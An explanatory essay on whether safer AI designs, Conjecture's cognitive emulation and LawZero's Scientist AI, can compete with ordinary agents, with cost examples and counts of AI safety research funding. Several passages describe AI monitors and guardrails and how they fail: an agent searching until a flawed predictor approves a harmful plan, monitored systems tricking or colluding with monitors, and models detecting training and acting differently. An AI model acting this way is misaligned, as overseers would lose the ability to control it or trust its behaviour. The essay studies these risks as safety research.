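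### The question Conjecture did not answer

A reader commenting on the proposal asked whether CoEm could compete with end-to-end deep learning. The reader also asked whether users would prefer CoEm if it could compete, and whether the plan was otherwise for lawmakers to ban everything that lacked its benefits.

In March 2023, three other readers raised much the same question in *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, asking whether CoEm would work only if governments around the world stopped developers from using Magic. Conjecture promised a post answering their questions within a couple of weeks. Someone later asked whether it still planned to write one, but received no reply in the discussion. Conjecture's later publications give two partial answers, one commercial and one political.

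Conjecture's *Our Story* gives the commercial answer by comparing the company to the Wright brothers. The Wrights' competitors concentrated on engines, and several died testing their aircraft. The Wrights first developed gliders that they could control and land safely, which let them keep testing and improving, and Conjecture says this is why they won. In the analogy, language models correspond to the engines and CoEm to the glider.

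The comparison with the Wrights works only if unsafe developers suffer for their mistakes. An inventor who crashed could not build another aircraft, but a company whose model misleads a customer can release a better one next month. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) weaken the comparison themselves. They argue that in most engineering, people can build only as much as they understand, and things soon break when they go further. They consider AI an exception because developers can make a model more capable by adding data and computing power without understanding it any better. If they are right, a company that puts control first has no advantage like the Wrights'.

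Conjecture also expected customers to pay for predictable systems, and some probably would. If a mistake costs a firm $100 and a CoEm makes two fewer mistakes in every 100 tasks, the firm can pay up to $2 more per task without losing money. The premium would shrink as ordinary models became more reliable. It also wouldn't slow other companies down, so Conjecture could make a profit while they went on to build the systems it feared.

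The roadmap ends with the political answer. Its forum version, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, states that the whole plan assumes society will choose "to not go straight for ASI" (artificial superintelligence). It refers readers to a separate plan, *A Narrow Path*, for the policy that would achieve this. This is the closest Conjecture came to answering the question about competition, and the answer assumes that CoEm would be developed in a coordinated world.

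A reader of the roadmap pointed out that developers often give up understanding to gain capability. Conjecture's side replied that choosing capable systems nobody understands is a political decision, and so a problem for governance rather than engineers. The reader thought governance would be unreliable here because the line between understandable and opaque systems is blurred and the incentives to cross it are huge. Christiano had raised the same objection to caps on ability.

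### Was there enough time?

Without such an agreement, CoEm has to be ready before other companies' systems become dangerous, with enough time left for the safety research it is meant to speed up. If *b* is the time needed to build it, *r* the time needed for that research, *t* the time until other systems become dangerous, and *d* any delay that governments can impose on them, the plan works only if *b + r ≤ t + d*.

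One reader of the proposal expected cognitive emulation (CoEm) to take 10 to 15 years and mainstream AI to become catastrophically dangerous within about five. On these estimates, somebody would have to hold other systems back for five to ten years, even if the safety research took no time. The reader complained that Conjecture had not mentioned this. Possible ways to gain time included monitoring computing power, testing models for dangerous abilities, and having states shut down rogue systems by force.

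The reader's estimate of 10 to 15 years is probably too high for Conjecture's design. The reader based it on how complex the brain is and how few people know both neuroscience and machine learning, but Conjecture did not plan to model the brain's circuits. The reader also thought that hundreds or thousands of people with hundreds of millions or billions of dollars might finish in two or three years, but guessed that Conjecture had a handful of people and a few million dollars.

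Another reader was more hopeful about the late start and cited the race to sequence the human genome. A competitor joined nearly seven years in, using a different technology, and finished at about the same time as the original project. But the competitor caught up by using a faster method, and Conjecture had described its own method as slower.

The research might also require more than human ability. A sceptic thought there was probably only a small gap between an AI system that is very helpful for alignment research and one that is very dangerous. In that case, an ordinary model would reach the helpful stage first and become dangerous before CoEm caught up. Raising the cap on CoEm's abilities would help it catch up, but would weaken the safety argument for having a cap.

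### How fast is a human-level system?

The human-level cap is hard to define. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation*, a forum post from April 2023, asks whether a system is still at human level if it writes in seconds what takes a person hours. The post is concerned with institutions that depend on people being slow. For example, an authoritarian government can often suppress a protest because protesters need time to organise, and CoEms that communicated much faster might organise one before the police could react.

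Speed matters just as much to the plan's usefulness. One critic objected that a single CoEm working at human speed could do only what an employer could already hire a person to do, while a thousand CoEms running a thousand times faster would be a completely different system. Together they would do a million hours of work every hour, and nobody has experience governing a system like that.

The first half of this objection is overstated. A CoEm that worked at human speed for a tenth of a human wage would find many buyers, and a laboratory could run many of them on separate problems. But when each step of the research depends on the last, extra copies help less than extra speed. The pressure to run CoEms faster would therefore be greatest in the safety research they were meant for.

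One reader thought lawmakers could state in simple words a rule that an AI system may do only what an employer could pay an employee to do. This rule has the same difficulty, because a regulator would have to decide whether it means one employee working for an afternoon or ten thousand working for a year.

The cap is also hard to predict. The March questions compare a CoEm to a two-year-old whose brain scientists fully understand. The scientists could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same brain will do at 30. A system that learns could similarly develop abilities beyond the human range, so its designers would have to limit what it learned as well as check what it could already do.

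### From emulation to software tools

By December 2024, CoEm was the last of five phases in the roadmap, though Leahy and Alfour said they had already done a fair amount of work on it. The first phase was Tactics, a platform for building and running small programs that call a language model. The second was a programming language for such programs. In the third, developers would combine many small programs into large systems that people could still understand. In the fourth, they would teach a model selected facts and check what it had learned from each.

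The roadmap takes its example for the third phase from Voyager, a system that used GPT-4 to play the computer game Minecraft:

1. The model writes a short program for a simple task, such as making a chest.
2. The system stores the program as a skill.
3. For a harder task, the model writes a new program that can reuse earlier skills.
4. Only these programs act in the game, so a person can read what the system has learned to do.

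Voyager became more capable this way without a larger or more opaque model. But its library filled with clumsy skills, such as one for catching exactly five fish and a second version of one for mining five pieces of coal. Keeping such a library in order is part of the extra work that makes the path slower.

In the fourth phase, Conjecture would ideally have trained a model on patterns of reasoning without facts, then added the facts one at a time. It could not afford to, so it worked on adjusting existing models instead. Those models already contain a great deal that nobody understands, so Conjecture gave up some of the control that the design was supposed to provide.

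Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress on this research but did not expect it to appear in public products soon. According to Longterm Wiki, the key publications on Conjecture's research page are the CoEm proposal, the roadmap and a series of discussions with other organisations. The company's latest articles, published after the roadmap, were tutorials on making simple games with Tactics. Conjecture does not appear to have published a test comparing a CoEm with an end-to-end model on the same work, which would have shown how much slower or weaker the CoEm was.

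Conjecture withheld technical details of CoEm in 2023 because other companies were racing to build powerful AI. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* argues for caution because the mere existence of a successful new architecture would lead others to copy it, perhaps without its safety properties. The author wondered whether CoEm was "just another horse entering the race". But without the details, other developers could not adopt the design, and outside researchers could not check whether it was safer or estimate its alignment tax.

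Leahy was chief executive of Conjecture until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. He is now US Executive Director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI development. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* describes him as focused on policy solutions to the threat from superintelligence. ControlAI's *About Us* reports that the organisation has drafted bills for Britain and the United States. Since mid-2025, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff on the need for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence.

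Such a prohibition would provide the condition that the 2024 roadmap assumed and give a slower design more time. But companies could still sell opaque, autonomous agents that fall short of superintelligence, and those are the systems a CoEm would have to match for most office work.

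## Can Scientist AI answer the competitiveness objection?

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors would try to build an AI system without goals and leave its intelligence uncapped, whereas Conjecture wanted to cap a system's abilities. Bengio leads this work at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025, which hopes to make systems both powerful and safe.

Scientist AI could survive competition in more ways than cognitive emulation could. Developers could attach it to their own agents, scientists could use it for research, engineers could build a new kind of agent around it, and governments could pay for it or require it.

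### From theories to answers

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 has two components. A world model generates theories of what caused the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probabilities of possible answers to questions.

A theory gets more weight if it explains the data well and takes little information to state. Each extra bit of description halves its starting weight, so a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. According to the Scientist AI proposal, this should count against theories that contain a hidden agenda, because describing an agent's goals takes extra bits.

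The inference machine takes a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Suppose the reading on a chemical plant's pressure gauge is climbing. There is a 70% chance that the gauge is faulty, in which case the plant has a 0.1% chance of exploding if it keeps running, and a 30% chance that a valve is blocked, in which case the chance of an explosion is 20%. The weighted average is about 6%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report 0.1%, and the operators might leave the plant running.

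Averaging over every possible theory would take far too much computation, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. It can train partly on artificial examples that the world model generates. The rules of Go, for instance, fit on a page of code, but a program can use them to generate as many games as it needs. "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" therefore argues that Scientist AI should need much less real-world data than a language model does.

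If Scientist AI's proponents are right, their approach would have a competitive advantage. But they acknowledge that model-based systems have done best in games, where programmers supply the rules, and less well where a system has to discover the rules itself. Researchers had tried the proposed methods for weighing theories only in particular domains, with networks much smaller than those of the leading AI companies.

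In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to build a version of Scientist AI by fine-tuning an existing language model to estimate risks and explain its estimates. In the long term, they planned to train a version from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may have picked up their goals along with their knowledge.

### The 2026 safety argument

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues covers only the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that makes predictions, and only in the version trained from scratch.

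Scientist AI's training data would distinguish facts from claims. A fact is something that somebody has measured, computed or proved. Most other text counts as a claim, with a note of who made it and when. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the data record only that the website stated it. The Predictor then has to estimate from its other evidence whether the Earth is flat. Users can therefore ask what is true rather than what people would say. The proposal specifies what this labelling must achieve but does not provide a finished method for it.

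The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given the training data and a set of initial assumptions. Here, a predictor is honest if it reports this probability regardless of the consequences of its answer. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for example because it has too little data.

Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor can learn to forecast those effects, but developers must not use them to choose which version to keep. This rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a model for bringing about events in the world.

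The paper's example is a marker that moves left or right along a line at random, where publishing a prediction of the next step affects which way it goes. A predictor with a goal could steer the marker to +5 by favouring "right" whenever the marker was below 5 and "left" whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor could not do this, because the line is symmetrical, so any pull towards +5 would need an equal pull towards −5. It could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image, so the protection is incomplete.

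Training might also produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The authors define a predictor as dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a limit the designers have set. Their main theorem bounds the chance of this:

1. Sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the honest ones.
2. Find the share of dangerous predictors in each band before training, and call the largest share R.
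3. Find the largest factor by which training raises the share in any band, and call it C.
4. At every stage of training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines. Showing that R and C are small is much harder, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

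They expect C to be small because training gives no direct signal about which predictors are dangerous, so it could favour them only by accident. They expect R to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 important replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in 100 made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of a predictor making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

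The paper presents this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. In practice, mistakes often share a cause. If one predictor in 100 underestimated the harm that flattery does to vulnerable people, it might make all 10,000 mistakes at once, and R would be about one in 100. The paper acknowledges that a systematic error like this would be dangerous, but argues that it is likely to be rare because it would tend to conflict with the predictor's other answers, and training penalises such conflicts.

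The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, hostile inputs or agents built on the Predictor. It also doesn't show that the training data contain enough information to recognise every serious hazard. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, accordingly describes the argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

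The paper reports no experiments but proposes several. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not prove it. Researchers could also fine-tune an existing language model with the new method to see whether it became safer and reasoned more accurately.

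LawZero's research page describes its experiments on existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and asked it which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could detect and locate the disturbances, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these types of disturbance during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently at other times. This is a reason to worry about current models, but it is no evidence of how well a Scientist AI would perform.

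### "No trade-off"

LawZero says that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This makes sense within the design, because as the Predictor's answers get closer to the honest probabilities, they become more accurate and leave less room for the errors that a harmful plan would need.

The competitiveness premise is about how a Scientist AI compares with ordinary models. A Scientist AI that improved from 70% to 80% on a set of questions might be safer as well as more accurate, but it would still lose customers to an ordinary model that scored 90% at the same price.

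Bengio and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI does not have to fall behind in this way. Labelling adds information to the training data without removing any, so in principle the system could learn whatever a language model learns from the same text, using the same kind of network and the same amount of computation. They have not tested this, and they describe it as an engineering requirement that any implementation would have to meet.

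Labelling 10 trillion words would also cost $1 million at an assumed price of 10 cents per million words, or $10 million at $1 per million. A leading AI company could easily afford either, but $10 million is a third of the roughly $30 million LawZero had at its launch.

### A guardrail for other companies' agents

A developer who adds a guardrail to an agent can keep the agent, so only the guardrail's own expense and delay count against it.

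In the 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail estimates the chance that a proposed action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation. The 2026 version compares the chance of harm if the system acts with the chance if it does nothing. That comparison works for sending an email, but doing nothing can be dangerous for a car on a motorway, which would need a safer fallback such as pulling over.

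A hypothetical company's agent takes 10,000 actions a day at 10 cents each, or $1,000 in total. Ten of the actions would do harm. Checking each action with the guardrail costs 3 cents in computation, which adds $300 a day, and a person reviews every blocked action at $2 each. The next table compares three blocking thresholds, using invented figures for a guardrail whose probabilities are accurate.

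| Block if the chance of harm is at least | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Daily cost of reviews | Total added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | $30 | $330 (33%) |
| 1% | 8 | 100 | $216 | $516 (52%) |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | $1,018 | $1,318 (132%) |

At the strictest setting, the company spends more than three times as much on reviews as on running the guardrail, and nearly all the reviews are of false alarms. A guardrail that better distinguished harmful actions from harmless ones could therefore save the company money even if each check cost more.

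Competition can also affect which threshold the company chooses. Lowering it from 10% to 1% blocks three more harmful actions for $186, or $62 each, while lowering it from 1% to 0.1% blocks one more for $802. If each harmful action does $5,000 of damage but the company bears only $300 of it, the company will stop at 1%, although society would benefit from 0.1%. Every developer might therefore adopt a guardrail and still set it too loosely. Making developers liable for all the damage would remove the incentive to do so.

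The checks also add about five and a half hours to the day's work if each takes two seconds and the agent has to wait for every result. The company could check only the actions that affect something outside its own computers. If there are 1,000 of these, the delay falls to 33 minutes and the cost of computation to $30, but the software has to identify those actions correctly.

A threshold for each action doesn't limit the total risk. If each of 10,000 actions has an independent 0.01% chance of causing a disaster, all of them pass even the strictest setting in the table, but the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the actions, but leave the details to future work.

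Making a guardrail capable enough may be harder than paying for its checks. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A more capable agent might find an action whose harm the guardrail could not foresee, such as adding a subtle flaw to a program. So even if a guardrail does not compete with agents for customers, its developers must still match each new generation of agents in the race to build more capable AI.

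The short-term version makes this easier, because its makers can fine-tune a leading language model. But the 2026 safety argument requires training from scratch, so it does not cover a guardrail made this way. Developers could also make such a guardrail themselves, and AI companies already use separate models to screen requests and answers. To compete, LawZero's version would need to miss fewer harmful actions or raise fewer false alarms than theirs. Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, calls Scientist AI the ideal solution for monitoring the most advanced AI systems, but the organisation's announcement does not compare it with existing guardrails.

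### Research without an autonomous researcher

Scientist AI could replace some uses of agents in research. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which the system proposes theories and experiments to tell them apart, people run the experiments, and the results become new data.

The system would choose experiments by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose a drug works either by blocking an enzyme or by activating a receptor, and both theories are equally likely. A blood test would be positive 90% of the time if the enzyme theory is right and 10% of the time if the receptor theory is right. A scan would be positive 60% and 50% of the time, respectively. The blood test would provide about 0.53 bits of information on average and the scan about 0.007, where one bit is enough to settle which theory is right. The blood test is the better choice unless the scan is far cheaper.

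Gwern argues that agents learn faster because they choose their own data. Scientist AI partly answers this argument because it would choose which data to ask for without needing a goal beyond learning more about the question. People would still have to approve and carry out the experiments, which would be a serious handicap in software or AI research, where an agent could run hundreds overnight. Ordinary code could run routine experiments, but only if the developers had decided in advance which kinds were safe.

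Bengio and colleagues also want scientists to use the system to find out whether safe superintelligent agents are possible and how to build them. Speed would help here too, but trust matters more than in most research, because an agent with hidden goals could propose a design with a back door that nobody noticed. Leike's argument that a developer could tolerate a large performance tax on its own alignment research applies well to this use, if the Scientist AI is capable enough in time.

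In other fields, Scientist AI would have to compete with language models and specialised scientific models, which also propose hypotheses and make predictions. Its advantage would be reliable probabilities. If events it rated 80% likely happened 80% of the time, a laboratory could use its predictions to decide how to spend its budget. Researchers could test this advantage fairly easily by giving a Scientist AI and an ordinary model the same unanswered questions and scoring both once the results were known.

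### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The 2025 paper proposes that Scientist AI could make predictions as if nobody would act on them. Like a counterfactual oracle, it would then have no incentive to choose answers for their effect on readers.

If Scientist AI predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecasts, its predictions may be less accurate when people do act on them. Suppose a bridge will take 10 minutes to cross if nobody reads the forecast. Thousands of drivers read that it will take 10 minutes, choose the bridge and cause a 40-minute delay. An ordinary system that learned from the results of its forecasts might avoid this mistake, and the safer system would then lose customers. The problem is much smaller in scientific research, because a prediction about a molecule doesn't change how the molecule behaves.

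By 2026, Bengio and colleagues wanted the Predictor to account for the effects of its answers. It would estimate what would happen if each possible forecast were published, and the surrounding software would look for a forecast that would still come true. For example, if a forecast of 20 minutes for a crossing would lead to an actual time of 30 minutes, and each extra minute in the forecast would deter enough drivers to shorten the crossing by a minute, the software would choose 25 minutes.

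Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if announced, as with a bank that will fail only if a trusted forecaster predicts it. The software would then choose by rules that people could read and check, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. If no forecast would come true exactly, it would choose one that came close.

This approach recovers much of the accuracy that the earlier version lost, although testing several forecasts takes more computation. Under this approach, the whole system also makes choices about what happens in the world, even though the Predictor has no preference. Somebody has to write the rules for those choices, and a company might prefer rules that increase its profits.

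### Turning the predictor into an agent

A sceptic could accept everything about guardrails and research and still say that customers want agents. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can act even if its Predictor has no goals. The surrounding software, called a scaffold, can search databases, use tools and carry out actions by explicit rules. An agent built on this principle might work as follows:

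1. The user gives the scaffold a task.
2. A separate model suggests possible actions.
3. The Predictor estimates how likely each action is to advance the task and how likely it is to do harm.
4. The scaffold discards the actions that are too risky and carries out the best of the rest.
5. It adds the result to the information for the next step.

The system's goal is then in the user's instructions and the scaffold's code, where people can inspect it. LawZero similarly describes its system as a generator, which can be creative, whose outputs are checked by a neutral estimator. If such a system worked as well as an ordinary agent, this would be the strongest of the replies, because customers would no longer have to give up autonomy for safety.

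The 2026 theorem covers only the Predictor, so it does not show that an agent of this kind would be safe. The design of a full agent is beyond the paper's scope. LawZero says it is currently researching how to extend the system to agents.

The theorem's protection could weaken because an agent searches for actions that get a good score. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If a person asks it about ten harmful plans, there is about a 0.1% chance that it approves any of them. If an agent generates 100,000 harmful plans during its search, about ten will pass. Some of these may look like the most effective ways to do the task, so the agent is likely to choose one.

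In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned of a similar problem, in which a system that plans with an overconfident model can discover "false treasures", plans that work only in the model. Averaging over many theories should help, because a plan then has to look good under more than one of them. It wouldn't help if all the theories missed the same hazard.

An agent built this way might also learn more slowly than its competitors. Ordinary agents improve through reinforcement learning, but training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would break consequence-invariance, so the safety argument would no longer apply. The Predictor could still learn from records of other agents' actions, and developers could add the results of its own actions to the training data for a later version. Some training in reasoning might also be allowed, because it would reward more accurate predictions rather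 than changes to the world. How much the restriction would reduce capability is an open question that experiments could help answer.

Users might not keep the safeguards. Someone with full access to the Predictor could use it in a scaffold without a guardrail, and the resulting system might do more tasks, or do them faster, than the protected version. Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of Scientist AI check users' questions and block dangerous ones, but this works only while the developer controls access. They accept that technical measures alone cannot solve the problem, which also requires security and law.

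Being easy to convert into an agent therefore helps Scientist AI compete but makes it less useful as an alternative to agents. If adding a scaffold to the Predictor produces an agent as good as any on the market, a government that allows the Predictor and forbids agents will have to watch what people do with it. Such a rule is easier to enforce if the conversion is difficult or the resulting agent is poor, but customers then have more reason to buy ordinary agents.

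### Money, rules and agreements

Bengio and colleagues rely on global coordination as well as the market. In 2025, they wrote that coordination is the only solution to competition between companies and countries, which they described as a game in which everyone may lose. They hoped that a safer way to get many of AI's benefits would make countries more willing to agree to regulations.

Christiano wanted safety methods competitive enough to need little coordination. In this reply, Bengio and colleagues instead hope that a useful non-agentic system will reduce what countries give up by coordinating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country values agents at 100, Scientist AI at 70 and having no advanced AI at 20. By agreeing to forgo agents, the country gives up 80 if it has no substitute, but only 30 if it can use Scientist AI. Scientist AI can therefore make coordination easier without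 matching agents. However, the country could still gain 30 by secretly breaking the agreement, and if it could quickly turn its Scientist AI into an agent, inspectors would have little time to notice.

A system also has to be built before it can make an agreement more attractive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, over three times LawZero's launch funding. In March 2025, shortly before LawZero launched, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, more than 1,300 times LawZero's launch funding. LawZero has since attracted more supporters. The 2026 paper acknowledges support from the Gates Foundation and from public bodies such as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. Private donations and research grants can pay for theory and small experiments,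 but training a system from scratch to match the leading agents would take far more money.

Bengio and colleagues deal with uncertainty about timing by working on both versions at once, so that a fine-tuned guardrail is available if dangerous agents arrive before the full Scientist AI. They call this "anytime preparedness". It is a sensible approach, though the version ready first would offer weaker assurances.

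LawZero might not have to match the leading companies' spending if it could persuade one of them to adopt its training method. To do so, it could train a small Scientist AI and a small language model on the same text with the same amount of computation, then compare their accuracy. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would show whether the gap grew or shrank. If the Scientist AI needed less data, as its designers expect, a company would have a commercial reason to train a larger one.

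Regulation could create demand even if the method remained more expensive. A government could require an independent guardrail for every powerful agent and limit the risk each action may carry. In the invented example, each company would pay the $1,318 a day for the strictest setting, and none would lose customers to a rival with a looser one. Before writing such a rule, the government would need to know how many harmful actions a real guardrail stops and how many harmless ones it blocks. LawZero could start measuring both with its short-term version, without waiting to train a Scientist AI from scratch.

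## How much work does each agenda get, and did the premise cause the neglect?

Most published counts of who works on what in AI safety come from yearly surveys called the shallow reviews. According to Manifund's *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* (2024), a fundraising page for the second survey, two people wrote the first one in 2023 without pay and checked their summaries with a couple of dozen researchers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* spent about an hour on each entry, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a project of Arb Research, spent about two hours.

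### Counting people and money

The surveys estimate how many people work on each agenda, counting part-time staff as fractions of a full-time post.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training existing models to behave better | About 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 500 |
| Interpretability (working out what a model computes) | About 80 | Over 100 | 100–200 on its largest branch |
| AI control (getting useful work safely from models that may be hostile) | About 10 | 9 | 5–50 |
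| Guaranteed-safe AI (checking actions against a mathematical model) | About 6 | 10–50 | 10–100 |
| Cognitive emulation | About 11 | 1–10 | No entry |
| Scientist AI | No separate entry | Part of guaranteed-safe AI | 1–10 |

The categories changed between surveys, so a difference along a row may not reflect a real change in the amount of work. Oracles and comprehensive AI services (CAIS) have no entries of their own in the 2025 review. Of its roughly 800 links, two are for Scientist AI and five for guaranteed-safe AI, compared with 22 for control and 44 for one interpretability technique.

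All these figures are rough. After the 2024 survey appeared, one researcher corrected the number for his group to two. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, said the whole field plausibly had 300 full-time technical researchers, less than a third of what the survey gave that year for a single category. Both figures could be right, because the survey counted teams at AI companies that train models to follow instructions, which makes models more useful as well as safer. Another count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, missed several organisations that a reader later named.

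Funding is harder to count. The 2023 survey valued one OpenAI safety team's resources at about $100 million, because the company had promised the team 20% of its computing power. A reader of the 2024 review later pointed out that Leike, who had helped lead the team, said OpenAI was not keeping the promise. That review lists $6.4 million for control research at the nonprofit Redwood Research and more than $10 million for guaranteed-safe AI, but no figure for Conjecture. It lists $4 billion for Anthropic and marks the share spent on safety as unknown.

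Nobody outside the companies can count their unpublished work. Arb Research acknowledges that its survey mostly covers problems people can already write papers about, and that it leaves out most work on limiting AI capabilities. Both gaps could hide work on cognitive emulation. The small publication counts may also be unreliable, since a company listed in the 2025 review complained that its three entries had invented titles.

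Even so, the 2024 figures imply that at least a hundred people were training existing models for each person working on cognitive emulation. Most of this gap comes from people working at the companies. The 2024 review estimates that, among independent organisations, Redwood had nine people and FAR AI, a nonprofit that does many kinds of safety research, had 25. Conjecture had one to ten, which is smaller but not vastly so.

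### What developers and funders ask for

In 2025, members of Anthropic's alignment team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which describes work researchers could do now to help AI developers make future systems safe. They suggested better tests of what models can do and how they behave, ways of reading a model's reasoning, defences against attack, and methods for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. They also suggested having one AI system monitor another, much as a Scientist AI guardrail would. They wanted researchers to study how a monitor could fail when it was most needed, for example because the monitored system had tricked it or was colluding with it.

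None of these directions involves replacing the agent with something else. Anthropic says the list is not comprehensive and doesn't make low cost a condition. But a list of work that developers would find useful is unlikely to include a design they would have to build instead of their own products.

According to the 2024 review, Google DeepMind's programme is to steer training towards aligned AI and keep monitoring as capabilities grow. Britain's AI Security Institute focuses on testing models, measuring harms and working out what would make a convincing case that a system is safe. It had about $16 million in announced funding for 2023–24 and between 10 and 50 staff. Both programmes start from the kind of AI that companies already make.

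Britain also pays for something more ambitious. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) sets out a programme at the country's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to build a gatekeeper that would keep an autonomous agent within agreed limits. The surveys class this as guaranteed-safe AI, which works roughly as follows:

1. People, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the part of the world that the agent will affect.
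2. They specify which states of that world are unsafe. In an electricity grid, one might be an overloaded power line.
3. An AI system proposes an action and supplies a proof that it won't lead to an unsafe state, or at least a limit on the probability that it will.
4. A separate program checks the proof, and the gatekeeper lets the action through only if the proof holds.

Nobody has to find out what the AI system really believes or wants, but the mathematical model has to describe the right things. If it leaves out the temperature of the transformers, a plan that burns one out could pass the check.

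ARIA makes competitiveness part of the programme's goal. By the end of the programme, it wants to show that AI can improve both the performance and robustness of existing operations in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. This standard is easier to meet than Christiano's, because existing operations may use little AI. ARIA also expects a gatekeeper to allow business uses of AI where reliability matters, beyond entertainment, media, advertising and sales.

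### Reasons people gave

Few people have written that they decided against a design because it would be uncompetitive. Christiano said that his requirements narrowed the approaches he considered, and Ngo advised technical researchers to focus on unbounded agents partly because he expected such agents to overtake AI services.

One reader of Conjecture's 2023 proposal for cognitive emulation said it "massively" lowered their expectations of the company. The reader thought that a small organisation produces value through components that others can add to their own work, such as Conjecture's earlier interpretability research. They saw cognitive emulation as disconnected from everyone else's work, so it would have an impact only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful.

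One complaint in the same discussion was that anyone who wanted to build competitive general AI from scratch, even within five years of the leaders, had to start much earlier, and that the project would have looked better if Conjecture had announced it seven years before. The discussion also included a defence of the proposal, on the grounds that researchers mostly don't know how to align AI, so an idea that is very different from the others and not obviously bad deserves some credit. Another point in its favour was that projects that will probably achieve little but might succeed spectacularly tend to be neglected.

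In a comment on the 2024 review, an unfunded researcher described a plan to write a general AI system in simple, readable code. The criticism this researcher heard most often was that such attempts had not worked well before and that the conventional approach would almost inevitably reach superintelligence faster. This combines a technical objection with a competitive one, so it is hard to tell which did more to put people off.

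These statements come from researchers and forum readers. Grant-makers seldom publish why they reject proposals, so there is little direct evidence that the premise has determined who gets funded.

### Other reasons for neglect

Some researchers doubt that the designs would work. The 2024 review cites Adam Gleave of FAR AI, who was not convinced the ambitious versions of guaranteed-safe AI were achievable. He also thought a paper on a "Bayesian oracle", a forerunner of Scientist AI, skipped the hard parts of the safety problem. A commenter objected that Gleave gave no reasons. His doubts, which had nothing to do with competitiveness, could still have influenced other people.

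Vagueness also discourages researchers from working on an agenda. The 2023 survey listed no publications for cognitive emulation, so a researcher who liked the idea had no method to test or experiment to repeat.

Work on existing models is much easier to begin than work on a Scientist AI. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that aligning superhuman AI is a machine-learning problem that researchers can study scientifically as models become more advanced. A student can download a language model and test a new way of monitoring it within weeks. No Scientist AI trained from scratch is available to download, and a university laboratory could not afford to train a large one.

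FAR AI's description of its purpose suggests that both money and commercial interests contribute to neglect. It says it takes on research that is too big for academics and independent researchers but does not fully suit the leading AI companies. Its examples are prototypes of very ambitious ideas and work on embarrassing problems with the companies' own models.

Commercial interests alone could explain the largest category in the surveys. Companies would train their models to follow instructions even if nobody had worried about an alignment tax, because customers prefer models that do. Belief in the competitiveness premise can affect only people who are free to choose what to work on or fund, mainly academics, nonprofits, grant-makers and some company researchers.

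### Telling the explanations apart

If the competitiveness premise determines which work survives, we would expect research to continue on the parts of each agenda that developers can add to their agents and to stop on the parts meant to replace agents.

Several rival explanations would produce much the same pattern. Add-ons are cheaper to test than replacements, need less computing power and are easier for companies to use. Suppose the pattern had a 90% chance of appearing if the premise were the main cause and an 80% chance if cheap experiments were. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would see the pattern and raise the probability that the premise was the main cause only to 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7). Cases where the explanations imply different patterns are more informative.

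| Case | What the premise predicts | What a rival explanation predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prediction with language models, which is cheap to test but would not match an agent | Little work | A lot of work, if cheap experiments decide | One person with $33,200 in 2023 |
| A mathematically verified gatekeeper, which is an add-on but expensive to develop | Support | Little work, if cheap experiments decide | Very roughly £50 million |
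| Theory that would apply to any AI system but is hard to test | No special neglect | Little work, if technical difficulty decides | 1–10 people |
| A Scientist AI trained from scratch, which is an expensive replacement | Decline | Little work, if computing power decides | A new organisation and new funders |

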